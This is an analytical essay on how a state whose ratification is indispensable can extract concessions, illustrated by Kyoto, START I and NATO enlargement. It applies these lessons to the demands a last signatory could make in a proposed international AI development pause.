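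In January 2004 Günter Verheugen, a European commissioner, told a German parliamentary committee that Russia seemed to want a political package in which it would ratify Kyoto and the EU would ask less of it in the WTO talks. The main dispute in those talks was over natural gas. Russian industry paid about $28 per thousand cubic metres, roughly a quarter of the export price, which the EU regarded as an unfair advantage.

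The EU and Russia settled on 21 May 2004. According to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004), the EU dropped its demand for world-level prices and accepted an increase to between $49 and $57 by 2010. Putin said the same day that the EU's concessions were bound to help Kyoto and that Russia would speed up ratification. Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004) reported that Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, admitted days later that the EU had not got what it wanted.

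EU officials told The Economist (2004) that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. That may be literally true, but Alexander Golub, an economist at the American group Environmental Defense, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU dropped its demand on gas prices.

Putin had said in May that the timing of ratification was a matter for parliament, but parliament acted so quickly that this is hard to believe. When the government approved the protocol on 30 September, senior members of the Duma, the lower house, predicted that their committees would need until the end of the year or even the spring. The Duma received the text on 7 October and passed it on 22 October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house followed five days later by 139 to 1, according to RFE/RL. Putin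 signed the ratification in early November. Russia delivered it to the UN later that month, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, the date given in UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*.

### Did Russia extract a price?

The evidence for this is the timing, Putin's own words and the gas terms. Åslund (2004), in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe*, had proposed almost exactly this exchange six weeks earlier. He suggested, as a natural compromise, that Russia raise its gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years, which would have taken them to roughly $70 to $80. Åslund was already sympathetic to Russia's position, yet Russia agreed to much less than he proposed.

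Åslund also supplied two of the best arguments on the other side. He thought that ratifying would cost Russia nothing and that the EU's demand on gas was poorly justified. Russia argued that the demand went beyond WTO rules. The EU might therefore have eventually dropped it without any link to Kyoto. The Commission's statement, *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), described the agreed prices as in line with Russia's existing energy strategy, which would mean that Russia had promised only what it already planned to do.

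Russia also waited a long time for WTO membership. The EU could offer only its own support, and Russia still had to reach agreements with the United States, China and others. Georgia withheld its consent until November 2011, when Russia accepted outside monitoring of trade with two breakaway Georgian regions. Russia, too, had to make a concession to a state whose agreement it needed. It joined on 22 August 2012, according to the WTO's *Protocol on the Accession of the Russian Federation* (2012), four months before Kyoto's first set of targets expired.

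Russia could have practised holdup even though it stood to gain anyway. That gain means that whatever Russia extracted was rent, and it suggests that the EU could have conceded less if it had been willing to wait. Russia's position probably won it the larger forest allowance and easier gas terms, but neither was worth much compared with the income from credits that it lost when the United States withdrew.

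Both sides also lost little by waiting. Russia ratified 29 months after the EU, but Kyoto's emission limits didn't apply until 2008, so the delay didn't shorten the period they covered.

### START I: a condition that gave Ukraine leverage

In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up five months later, it left such weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992, all four became parties to START I through an additional protocol. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons.

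Russia's parliament approved START I in November 1992 but barred the government from exchanging the ratification documents until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the NPT. It asked for no payment. Like the governments that insisted on a strict rule for the test ban treaty, it didn't want to accept limits while a neighbour stayed free of them. But the condition let any of the three block an arms treaty between the two largest nuclear powers.

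Belarus joined the NPT in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994, which left only Ukraine. It had some 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. Moscow controlled the codes, so Ukraine could not simply have launched them, but nobody could remove them peacefully without its cooperation. Ukraine would therefore have been irreplaceable in practice even if Russia's parliament had set no condition.

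Ukraine wanted security guarantees, money to dismantle the missiles, and payment for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which Russia could dilute and sell as reactor fuel. In November 1993 its parliament approved START I with a long list of reservations and claimed the treaty obliged Ukraine to give up only 42% of the warheads.

Presidents Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk agreed to the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Under its annex (National Security Archive, *Trilateral Statement*, 1994), within ten months Russia would send Ukraine nuclear power station fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. According to the American record of the meeting (Clinton Presidential Library, 1994), all the warheads would leave Ukraine within 28½ months.

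The presidents put some of the terms in private letters, in which Russia agreed to cancel part of Ukraine's oil and gas debt as payment for the shorter-range warheads Ukraine had given up in 1992. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling, and in March 1994 it raised total aid, including economic aid, to $700 million. In a letter published by the University of Maryland, Kravchuk presented the package to his parliament as a compromise among the three states.

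Ukraine's parliament dropped its reservations to START I in February 1994 but didn't approve joining the NPT until November. On 5 December, Ukraine handed over its NPT documents in Budapest, START I entered into force, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed the security assurances, as Brookings' *The Trilateral Process* recounts. This was 25 months after Russia's parliament set its condition.

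### Was Ukraine compensated or did it collect rent?

Much of what Ukraine received was compensation in the strict sense. The uranium was valuable, since Russia had agreed in 1993 to sell the United States 500 tons of uranium from dismantled warheads for about $12 billion. The American money for dismantling covered a cost Ukraine would not otherwise have had.

Comparing Ukraine with Belarus, which joined the NPT early and without demanding anything in return, gives only limited evidence of what Ukraine gained by holding out. The Trilateral Statement promised uranium compensation to Belarus and Kazakhstan too, and both received the same security assurances as Ukraine on the same day in Budapest. Either Russia and the United States would have treated all three this way in any case, or Belarus benefited from Ukraine's bargaining.

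In January 1993, Yeltsin said Russia would offer Ukraine security guarantees that would take effect once it had joined both treaties, as Russia's chief negotiator recalled in *Russia in Global Affairs*. Ukraine held out for almost two more years and received similar guarantees. The delay seems to have gained it scheduled fuel deliveries, debt relief and more American aid, but not the binding commitment to its defence that it most wanted.

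Clinton wanted to settle with Ukraine partly because the NPT was due to expire in 1995 unless its members extended it, and a new nuclear state in Europe would have made extension harder. Some of Ukraine's bargaining power therefore came from a deadline unrelated to START I.

### What Russia's breaches imply

In the Budapest Memorandum, the three powers agreed to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They would go to the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered an attack or threat involving nuclear weapons, and consult if questions arose about the commitments, but none of them promised to defend Ukraine. Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum* introduces it as a document under which they "were to guarantee" Ukraine's territory, but American negotiators had insisted on the weaker word "assurances" in the English text.

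Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and invaded the whole country in February 2022. When Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014, Russia's foreign minister didn't attend.

Russia gave Ukraine both the reactor fuel and the assurances in return for the warheads, under the same set of agreements, but only the fuel kept its value. According to Middle East Transparent, Russia delivered the fuel while Ukraine was transferring the warheads. If Russia had stopped deliveries, Ukraine could have kept the remaining warheads. The assurances mattered mainly after the last warhead had left, when Ukraine had nothing more to withhold.

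Suppose the last signatory to a pause would lose 20 by joining, and the others offer it a security guarantee worth 30 if they keep it. A government that sees a 50% chance that they will keep it would value the guarantee at 15 and refuse. It would join only if it put the chance above two-thirds. Since Russia broke its security assurances to Ukraine in 2014, governments that bargain over security have had good reason to put the chance lower, even when the promise comes from a state with a better record than Russia's. Honest signatories therefore have to offer more, or offer something they can deliver at once.

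The United States and Britain didn't break their promises, and from 2022 they gave Ukraine weapons and money on a scale that the memorandum didn't require, so the case doesn't show that every such promise is worthless. Ukraine's error, if it made one, was to accept a promise of restraint from the one signatory with a motive to attack. But it had few alternatives in 1994, when its economy was shrinking fast and it had no control over the launch codes.

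### NATO: when every member has a veto

Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires members to agree unanimously before inviting a new state, and each member must then ratify its accession. Finland and Sweden applied in May 2022, three months after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. NATO then had 30 members, and no other state could take the place of one that refused.

Turkey objected at once. It accused both countries, especially Sweden, of sheltering members of Kurdish groups that it regards as terrorist, as well as followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whom it blames for a 2016 coup attempt. It wanted dozens of people extradited and an end to the limits on arms sales that both countries had imposed in 2019, after Turkey sent troops into northern Syria. At a summit in Madrid on 28 June 2022, the three governments signed a memorandum in which the two countries promised to meet many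 of these demands, and Turkey let the process begin.

By the end of September 2022, 28 members had ratified both accessions, leaving only Turkey and Hungary. Sweden resumed arms exports to Turkey, amended its constitution to allow tighter limits on groups involved in terrorism, and made it a crime from June 2023 to take part in a terrorist organisation. Sweden didn't carry out most of the extraditions Turkey had requested. In December 2022 its supreme court blocked the extradition of Bülent Keneş, a journalist whom President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had named in public.

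Finland and Sweden had hoped to join together, but in early 2023 Finland went ahead alone. Hungary and Turkey ratified its accession in the last week of March, and it joined on 4 April. Finland has the long border with Russia, so admitting it first gave NATO much of what it wanted from the enlargement while the dispute over Sweden continued.

On his way to the next summit, in Vilnius in July 2023, Erdoğan made a new demand, that the EU first open the way to Turkish membership. Sweden agreed to support Turkey's application, closer customs ties and easier visas for Turks. In return Erdoğan promised to send Sweden's accession to parliament, and he did so in October. The EU agreed to nothing, and Turkey's membership talks remained frozen.

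### The F-16s and the Gripens

Turkey's largest gain came from the United States. In October 2021, Turkey had asked to buy 40 new F-16 fighter jets and 79 kits to modernise older ones. Sweden applied to join NATO seven months later, so Turkey did not invent the request as a condition for ratification. President Joe Biden's administration supported the sale, but leading members of Congress opposed it because of Turkey's human rights record, its disputes with Greece and its purchase of Russian air defence missiles.

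The dispute over Sweden gave Congress another reason to refuse the sale. In February 2023 a bipartisan group of senators wrote that Congress could consider it once Turkey had ratified. Each side was withholding something the other needed, and by December Erdoğan was openly saying that the two parliaments should act at the same time.

Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's accession on 23 January 2024, by 287 votes to 55. The State Department waited until the ratification documents had reached Washington and then, on 26 January, formally notified Congress of a $23 billion sale. Canada lifted its own restrictions on arms exports to Turkey a few days later.

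The order of events leaves little doubt that the sale and the ratification were linked, but it is less clear which side gained. Turkey was paying for the aircraft, so the concession was permission to buy them, which Congress might have withheld for years if it had wanted nothing from Turkey. But for much of 2023, Turkey's refusal to ratify was one of the obstacles to the sale. Turkey probably got the aircraft earlier because of its position, but it probably could have had them earlier still by ratifying sooner.

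Hungary's demands were vaguer. Its officials complained that Swedish politicians had insulted Hungarian democracy, and the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, asked for respect. He had promised that Hungary would not be the last to ratify, but after the Turkish vote it was the only member left. He invited his Swedish counterpart, Ulf Kristersson, to Budapest to negotiate. Sweden's foreign minister answered that he saw no reason to negotiate.

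Kristersson did go, on 23 February 2024, and announced that Hungary would buy four more Gripen fighters from the Swedish company Saab, adding to the 14 it leased. Saab would also open an AI research centre in Hungary. The Hungarian parliament approved Sweden's accession three days later by 188 votes to 6, and Sweden joined on 7 March, almost 22 months after it had applied.

Hungary's veto probably did not produce the Gripen deal. Hungary had flown the aircraft since 2006, and Saab would gladly have sold it more at any time. The visit may have mattered more to Orbán than the deal, because it let him claim to have settled a quarrel between equals.

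In the sunk-payment sequence, the last state to sign gets the most. Hungary signed last but got much less than Turkey, partly because it had less to bargain with. Turkey had grievances that its voters shared and wanted a purchase that the United States could approve. Hungary had no comparable request pending with Sweden, and after January it was the only holdout, facing 30 impatient allies.

Sweden could also tolerate a delay, because Britain had promised in May 2022 to come to its aid if it were attacked, and other allies had made similar statements. This outside option is one reason Sweden conceded so little to Hungary.

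### Comparing the three

The table measures each delay from the point at which the state's consent was plainly holding things up.

| Case | Delay | Gains probably due to its position | What it sought without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Kyoto | 29 months after the EU approved | Larger forest allowance, easier gas terms | Early WTO membership |
| Ukraine, START I | 25 months after Russia set its condition | Scheduled fuel, debt relief, more American aid | A binding security guarantee |
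| Turkey, NATO | 16 months after 28 members had ratified | Swedish legal changes, arms exports, earlier F-16 approval | Most extraditions, progress towards EU membership |
| Hungary, NATO | 17 months after 28 members had ratified | A prime minister's visit, perhaps better terms on Gripens | Little that it had stated clearly |

Most of the larger gains came from requests that states had made before they had bargaining power. Russia had applied to the WTO in 1993, eight years before it could block Kyoto, and Turkey wanted F-16s before Sweden wanted to join NATO. This makes it hard to prove that holdup caused a concession, because the other side might eventually have agreed anyway. It also makes demands easier to predict, since a government that becomes irreplaceable will probably start with what it was already asking for.

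States did worst when they accepted promises that depended on a third party or on later good behaviour. The EU could not admit Russia to the WTO on its own, nor could Sweden admit Turkey to the EU. States did better when they accepted things the other side could provide immediately, such as fuel, an accounting change or an export approval.

Of the concessions in these three cases, only Russia's forest allowance weakened the agreement that the other states were trying to bring into force. Negotiators could change the allowance by editing one figure in the text, without spending any money, which may be why they agreed so easily. A compute allowance in an AI pause would be attractive for the same reason.

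In all three cases the agreement lost fairly little value while the parties waited. Kyoto's limits were years away. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents noted that Ukraine was already removing warheads from some of its missiles (Atomic Archive, *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*, 1994). Sweden had promises from its allies. In an AI pause, laboratories would keep training while the parties bargained, so a wait of 16 to 29 months could remove most of the pause's benefit.

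### Why famous holdups mislead

All three agreements eventually took effect, each after a public quarrel and a visible concession. People remember them for these reasons, so the three cases are a biased sample of treaties.

The famous cases leave out governments that had a veto and didn't use it, and a veto alone isn't enough to predict whether a government will hold out. In 2022 each of NATO's 30 members could veto Sweden's membership, and 28 ratified within three months of signing the accession protocol without making any public demand. Turkey and Hungary, the other two, had approved Montenegro in 2017 and North Macedonia in 2020 with no comparable dispute. But Greece had blocked North Macedonia for ten years until the country agreed to change its name.

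Agreements that collapsed are missing too, since few histories cover the last signature needed for a treaty that never took effect. Suppose 100 treaties each come to depend on a single state. In 85 the state ratifies without asking for anything, in nine it demands a concession and gets one, and in six it demands too much and the treaty fails. The state therefore makes a demand 15% of the time, and two in five of those demands destroy the treaty. Someone who studied only the nine well-known successes would conclude that an irreplaceable state always makes a demand and always gets a concession.

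The famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often holdup happens and understate how much damage it does when it fails. A second omission has the opposite effect. Negotiators often satisfy a difficult government during drafting, and nobody later calls the result holdup. Russia's 1997 target, for example, let it keep emitting at its 1990 level and was worth far more to it than the forest allowance it fought for at Marrakech. A better sample would start with a list of treaties chosen before anyone looked at how ratification went, and would include what each state obtained during drafting as well as in return for its signature.

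## What a last state could demand in an AI pause

If governments negotiating an AI pause behave as Russia and Turkey did, the last state will mostly press requests it was already making. The largest existing dispute is over AI chips. The table lists what a last state could plausibly ask for.

| Demand | Who could supply it | Can the others take it back? | Effect on the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher training cap or an exemption | All signatories, by changing the text | Only if the holder agrees, and models already trained remain | Weakens it directly |
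| Keeping existing clusters | All signatories, by changing the text | Only if the holder agrees to shut them down | Small if they only run existing models, large if they train new ones |
| AI chips | United States, with Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers | Future deliveries only | Adds capacity that the pause must restrain |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Partly, by withholding parts and servicing | Adds capacity for many years |
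| Use of existing models | Mostly American companies | Yes, at once | Small, unless the outputs help train new models |
| A share of AI's benefits, such as medicines or revenue | Any rich signatory | Future payments only | None |
| Inspections against a secret breakout | Every state with large clusters | Yes, by expelling inspectors | Strengthens it |
| A promise not to sabotage or attack | The states able to do so | Yes, by breaking it | None, unless it protects a cheater |

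### Compute allowances

A state could ask for a higher cap on its training runs, an exemption for defence or medical research, or permission to keep its existing clusters. Negotiators could write any of these into the text as easily as they did Russia's forest allowance, and would be just as tempted to do so when talks were about to fail.

An allowance that looks small can still do a lot of damage to a pause. The draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Roughly calculated, a cluster of 10,000 H100s, less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute, would reach that limit in about three days. A state that could use such a cluster freely for a year could train a model with about 125 times the permitted compute.

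Permission to keep clusters for running existing models is much less dangerous than a training allowance, and many states would have good reason to want it because their businesses and public services already use those models. But the same chips can train new models, so the other states would need inspectors who could tell the two uses apart. A state that refused such inspectors would in effect be asking for a training allowance.

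In the earlier bargaining examples, a payment cost the five states exactly what it was worth to the sixth. An allowance may hurt the five more than it helps the sixth, because it weakens the pause and strengthens a rival. For illustration, the table assumes that each unit of allowance is worth 1 to the sixth state and loses the five 2, with V = 90 as before. Under Nash's rule with even bargaining, the two sides agree on the deal that maximises the product of their gains.

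| Sixth state's own gain (v) | Paid in money: sixth state / the five | Paid in allowances: sixth state / the five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 / 50 | 27.5 / 55 |
| −20 | 35 / 35 | 12.5 / 25 |

When the sixth state already wants the pause, the five do slightly better by giving it allowances, because they bargain harder when they lose twice what the sixth state gains. The sixth state loses far more than they gain from this. When it needs compensation, both sides do worse, and nearly half of the joint gain of 70 is lost. If the five lost 4.5 or more for each unit the sixth state gained, no allowance could make both sides better off. Allowances are therefore a particularly bad way to compensate a state with large real losses, although such a state may well ask for them.

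### Technology access

The five signatories may not be able to deliver the technology the sixth state wants, because a single government or company often controls it. The United States licenses exports of the best chips, but Taiwan makes most of them. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest features. The signatories' joint promise of "access" would mean little without these suppliers.

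Chips already delivered are hard to recover, and they add to the capacity that inspectors must find and watch. The United States has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Full delivery would add about 750,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 in raw computing speed. That would increase China's total compute by more than a third, based on Epoch AI's estimates through 2025. If the pause later collapsed, China would resume AI development from a stronger position.

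The timing of delivery also matters. If the five send chips as a goodwill gesture before the sixth state signs, and those chips would be worth 20 to it in a continued race but nothing during a pause, its own gain from the pause falls from 10 to −10. The payment it can expect for signing rises from 40 to 50 because the chips have improved its outside option. Chips that arrive after activation similarly make it more willing to leave.

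It is also unclear how much Beijing wants American chips. Stan reports that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed H200s in September. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An offer of more H200s might therefore do little to persuade Beijing.

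China has shown more interest in technology that would help it make its own chips. In 2025 it pressed for high-bandwidth memory and for an end to American controls on chip-design software, according to the risk analysts RANE (2025). These would be among the worst concessions to make in a pause, since they would raise China's chip output for years. Chipmaking machines would do the same, but they need spare parts and servicing by the maker's engineers, so the supplier would keep some control over their use.

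Access to existing models doesn't give a state more chips, and a company can end it by closing an account. The main risk is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale in September, but China's commerce ministry called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A last state might ask the others to permit distillation. The effect would depend on whether the pause also capped the training runs that used the outputs.

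A last state could demand a share of AI's benefits, such as new medicines or part of the revenue. Granting this would not harm the pause. The offer would appeal most to states without AI laboratories, which are the least likely to be essential to the pause.

### Security guarantees

A government that halts its laboratories may fear that a rival will continue in secret, sabotage its data centres, or attack while it is behind. It can reasonably ask for protection against each of these before it signs.

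The last state could demand intrusive inspections, which are the only measure that can do much about a secret breakout. Every state with large clusters would have to accept them, and that may be burdensome for the other states, particularly their militaries. But this is the only kind of demand that makes the pause more reliable, and the first signatories would benefit from it too.

A promise not to sabotage or attack has to come from the states that could do it. They can break it at any time, as Russia broke the Budapest assurances, and the victim of a cyberattack may struggle to prove who carried it out. Such a promise can also conflict with enforcement. A last state might accept the pause only if the others exempted it from the draft treaty's article on sabotage and military strikes. The others would then lose their strongest sanction against the state with the most bargaining power.

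The closest existing commitment between the United States and China is much narrower. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement limits how the two armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to develop stronger models.

### How China answered the call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Beijing would judge these two requests very differently, and most Chinese responses focused on the second.

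Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt its governance, according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. He named no terms on which China would slow down and did not rule out doing so. Castillo and Chan also note that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, so there is concern about the technology in China as well as in the United States.

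State media were harsher. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a report in the state-run Global Times that quoted three Chinese researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

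Two days later, the same newspaper published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which Qi (2026) presented American supporters and opponents of a slowdown as sharing the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no company would slow down.

The Global Times is often more combative than Chinese diplomats, and its commentary isn't a negotiating position, but the researchers' main complaint is serious. A pause that stopped both countries' training while the United States kept its chip controls would leave China with fewer chips and no way to catch up. Even a Chinese government that accepted every warning about AI risk could object to such a pause.

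### What Beijing has linked to chip controls

American officials disagree about whether chip controls should be open to bargaining. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". The Trump administration bargained over them in trade talks. RANE reports that during talks in May and June 2025, China linked its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, to American restrictions on AI chips.

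In 2026 the two governments mostly discussed AI safety and chip controls separately. Stan reports that AI safety was on the agenda at the May summit in Beijing, but the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up.

On 20 October, after Washington told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, China's commerce ministry came closest to linking U.S. restrictions to the two countries' AI dialogue. In one sentence, the ministry urged the United States to revoke its "discriminatory restrictive measures" and expressed hope that Washington would make good use of the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry did not make the dialogue conditional on the repeal.

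The United States tightened its controls again in November. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, said the rule would stop Chinese customers from getting round limits on chip sales by renting computing power abroad. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that offers Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s by a rough calculation. Data centres already above that level have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

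The rule could affect a large part of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

Beijing's public response was angry but limited. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in its reported remarks.

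A week later China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons. It had imposed the curbs in 2024 in retaliation for earlier American chip controls. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought the early announcement might have been a message to Trump, who had just helped bring back Jensen Huang, a supporter of chip sales to China, as Nvidia's chief executive.

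China has repeatedly linked minerals to chips, but it has not publicly offered to slow AI development in return for chips, or refused to slow it until it gets them. Judging by its existing complaints, if China became the last state needed for a pause, it would probably start by asking for an end to the November rule, and perhaps for memory chips and design software. It might also wait to see whether Trump loosened the controls for commercial reasons, which would make an offer to loosen them in return for its signature worth less.

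### Would trade pressure bring China in?

Salib (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein, makes the most direct proposal for this bargain in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not agree to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that Washington would drop its pressure if China agreed to slow down alongside the United States. Restricting chips and rented compute is the most obvious way to apply that pressure.

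In the bargaining model, throttling lowers the payment China could demand by making a continued race worse for it. Suppose China would lose 20 by joining a pause that fixed it in second place. With V = 90 and even bargaining, the others would have to pay it 55. If throttling made the race 30 worse for China, and the pressure ended when the pause began, China would gain 10 by joining and the payment would fall to 40.

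China could respond by making the race worse for the others. According to The Straits Times, China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, and its export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Fulco reports in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that the September summit made no headway on China's mineral restrictions. If retaliation left the other states 30 worse off, V would rise to 120 and the payment would return to 55. Both sides would have suffered during the talks without changing China's price. With even bargaining, throttling lowers the price only if it hurts China more than retaliation hurts the others.

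The effect of throttling also depends on how quickly China can replace American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates the ratio of American compute to compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. A transactional policy would let China rent American compute through large US cloud companies. A strict policy would enforce limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

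| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

By 2030, strict controls would more than triple the American advantage if China's chip industry struggled, but would add much less if it succeeded. Chinese leaders who are confident in their industry would have less reason to give way. The threat is also strongest in the near term, before new Chinese factories can replace what the controls take away.

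Threatening to throttle China works only if the United States also makes a believable promise to stop. If Beijing expects Washington to keep the controls even if China signs, it gains nothing by agreeing. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of controls believe the United States can pace itself only if China slows in parallel. A government that held this view might treat the controls as part of the pause and refuse to lift them in exchange for China's agreement. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between its two scenarios, and inconsistent pressure would make both the threat and the promise harder to believe.

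If, as Salib assumes, Chinese leaders won't accept permanent second place, making the race more painful won't change that. They might endure the restrictions and speed up their own chip programme. Even with pressure, the deal would need to give China some route to parity, or at least not lock in the American lead. Open pressure would also strengthen the case of Chinese commentators who say that talk of a slowdown is containment. Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027, which gives him a reason to want stable relations but also makes it politically risky to appear to have given in.

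Even so, Salib is probably right that an invitation alone won't be enough. The United States currently offers China no clear benefit for slowing down, and China would gain something if Washington were willing to lift its existing restrictions.

### The United States as the last state

Based on compute shares, the United States is irreplaceable under far more threshold rules than China is, although discussions of an AI pause usually treat China as the difficult signatory. U.S. officials have also objected to slowing down more plainly than Chinese officials have. If China and the others signed first, the United States could hold out for concessions, just as China could if it signed last.

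Different objections to a pause might be overcome by different terms. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China, and that companies could regulate themselves. A pause that also stopped China would answer the first objection if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan. If he means that literally, inspections are not enough, because even a pause that everyone obeyed would deprive the United States of a victory he expects.

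According to AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. A pause would leave those models in use, so he might reasonably ask for help against the attacks or for permission to keep training defensive systems. But training allowed for cyber defence could easily produce models that are also good at attack.

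The United States could ask to keep its existing clusters, to retain its chip controls during the pause, or to inspect Chinese facilities more closely than China inspected American ones. It might also revive old trade requests. Ng reports that Trump planned to ask Xi in Shenzhen to "do more for our farmers", and Washington also wants reliable supplies of Chinese minerals. Demanding soybean purchases in return for stopping an AI race would look no more absurd than linking a climate treaty to gas prices.

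American negotiators could also use the Senate as a domestic excuse. They would find it harder to argue that their industry would never accept a pause, since several heads of the leading AI companies have publicly supported slowing down.

### States that supply chips or host data centres

Chip suppliers have a different kind of leverage from the United States and China. Other states need the suppliers' help to deny chips and equipment to a state that stays outside the pause, and the suppliers can ask for something in return. Their signatures aren't needed to meet the threshold unless it lists them or gives them enough weight.

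Taiwan could help the most. A halt in frontier development might reduce demand for its chips, so it could fairly claim compensation for lost sales. It would probably care more about protection from China, which the other signatories would find very difficult to provide in an agreement that also needed China's signature. Washington is also pressing Taiwan to align its export controls with American ones. *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026) examines what that alignment requires under their trade agreement. Those requirements will affect how independently Taiwan could bargain.

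The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. Refusing to license them would limit how many advanced chips a country could make years later, so Dutch leverage would matter most in a long pause. South Korea's position is similar to Taiwan's, because its memory makers would lose sales if demand fell. Seoul might also ask for stronger American protection against North Korea.

The Gulf states have data centres and money to build more, but they depend on American chips. In November 2025 Washington approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and one of these groups includes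 the Gulf states, so Washington can put pressure on them fairly easily. They would gain leverage if they accumulated enough chips to host another country's laboratories during a pause. They could then ask for an allowance to keep their data centres busy.

The same rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. In pause negotiations, these five countries could make an obvious request for easier chip exports, which the United States could grant without spending money. But the United States already suspects these countries of passing chips to China, so easier exports would make a pause harder to police.

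The United States has begun to organise some of its suppliers through a group called Pax Silica. *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths* (Seth, 2026) describes the group's June summit in Washington as a meeting of countries that want to strengthen AI supply chains. The group could agree on what each supplier would get for helping to enforce a pause. Beijing would be unlikely to trust the group as a neutral enforcer, because one of Washington's aims is to reduce dependence on China.

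### Real security costs and exploited positions

A state's demand reflects a real burden if the pause would create the danger or loss that the demand addresses, and the state would still need the concession if it were not the last to sign. A request to inspect a rival's data centres usually meets both conditions. A state that asks for more than would make up for its loss is exploiting its position, even if the request is closely related to security.

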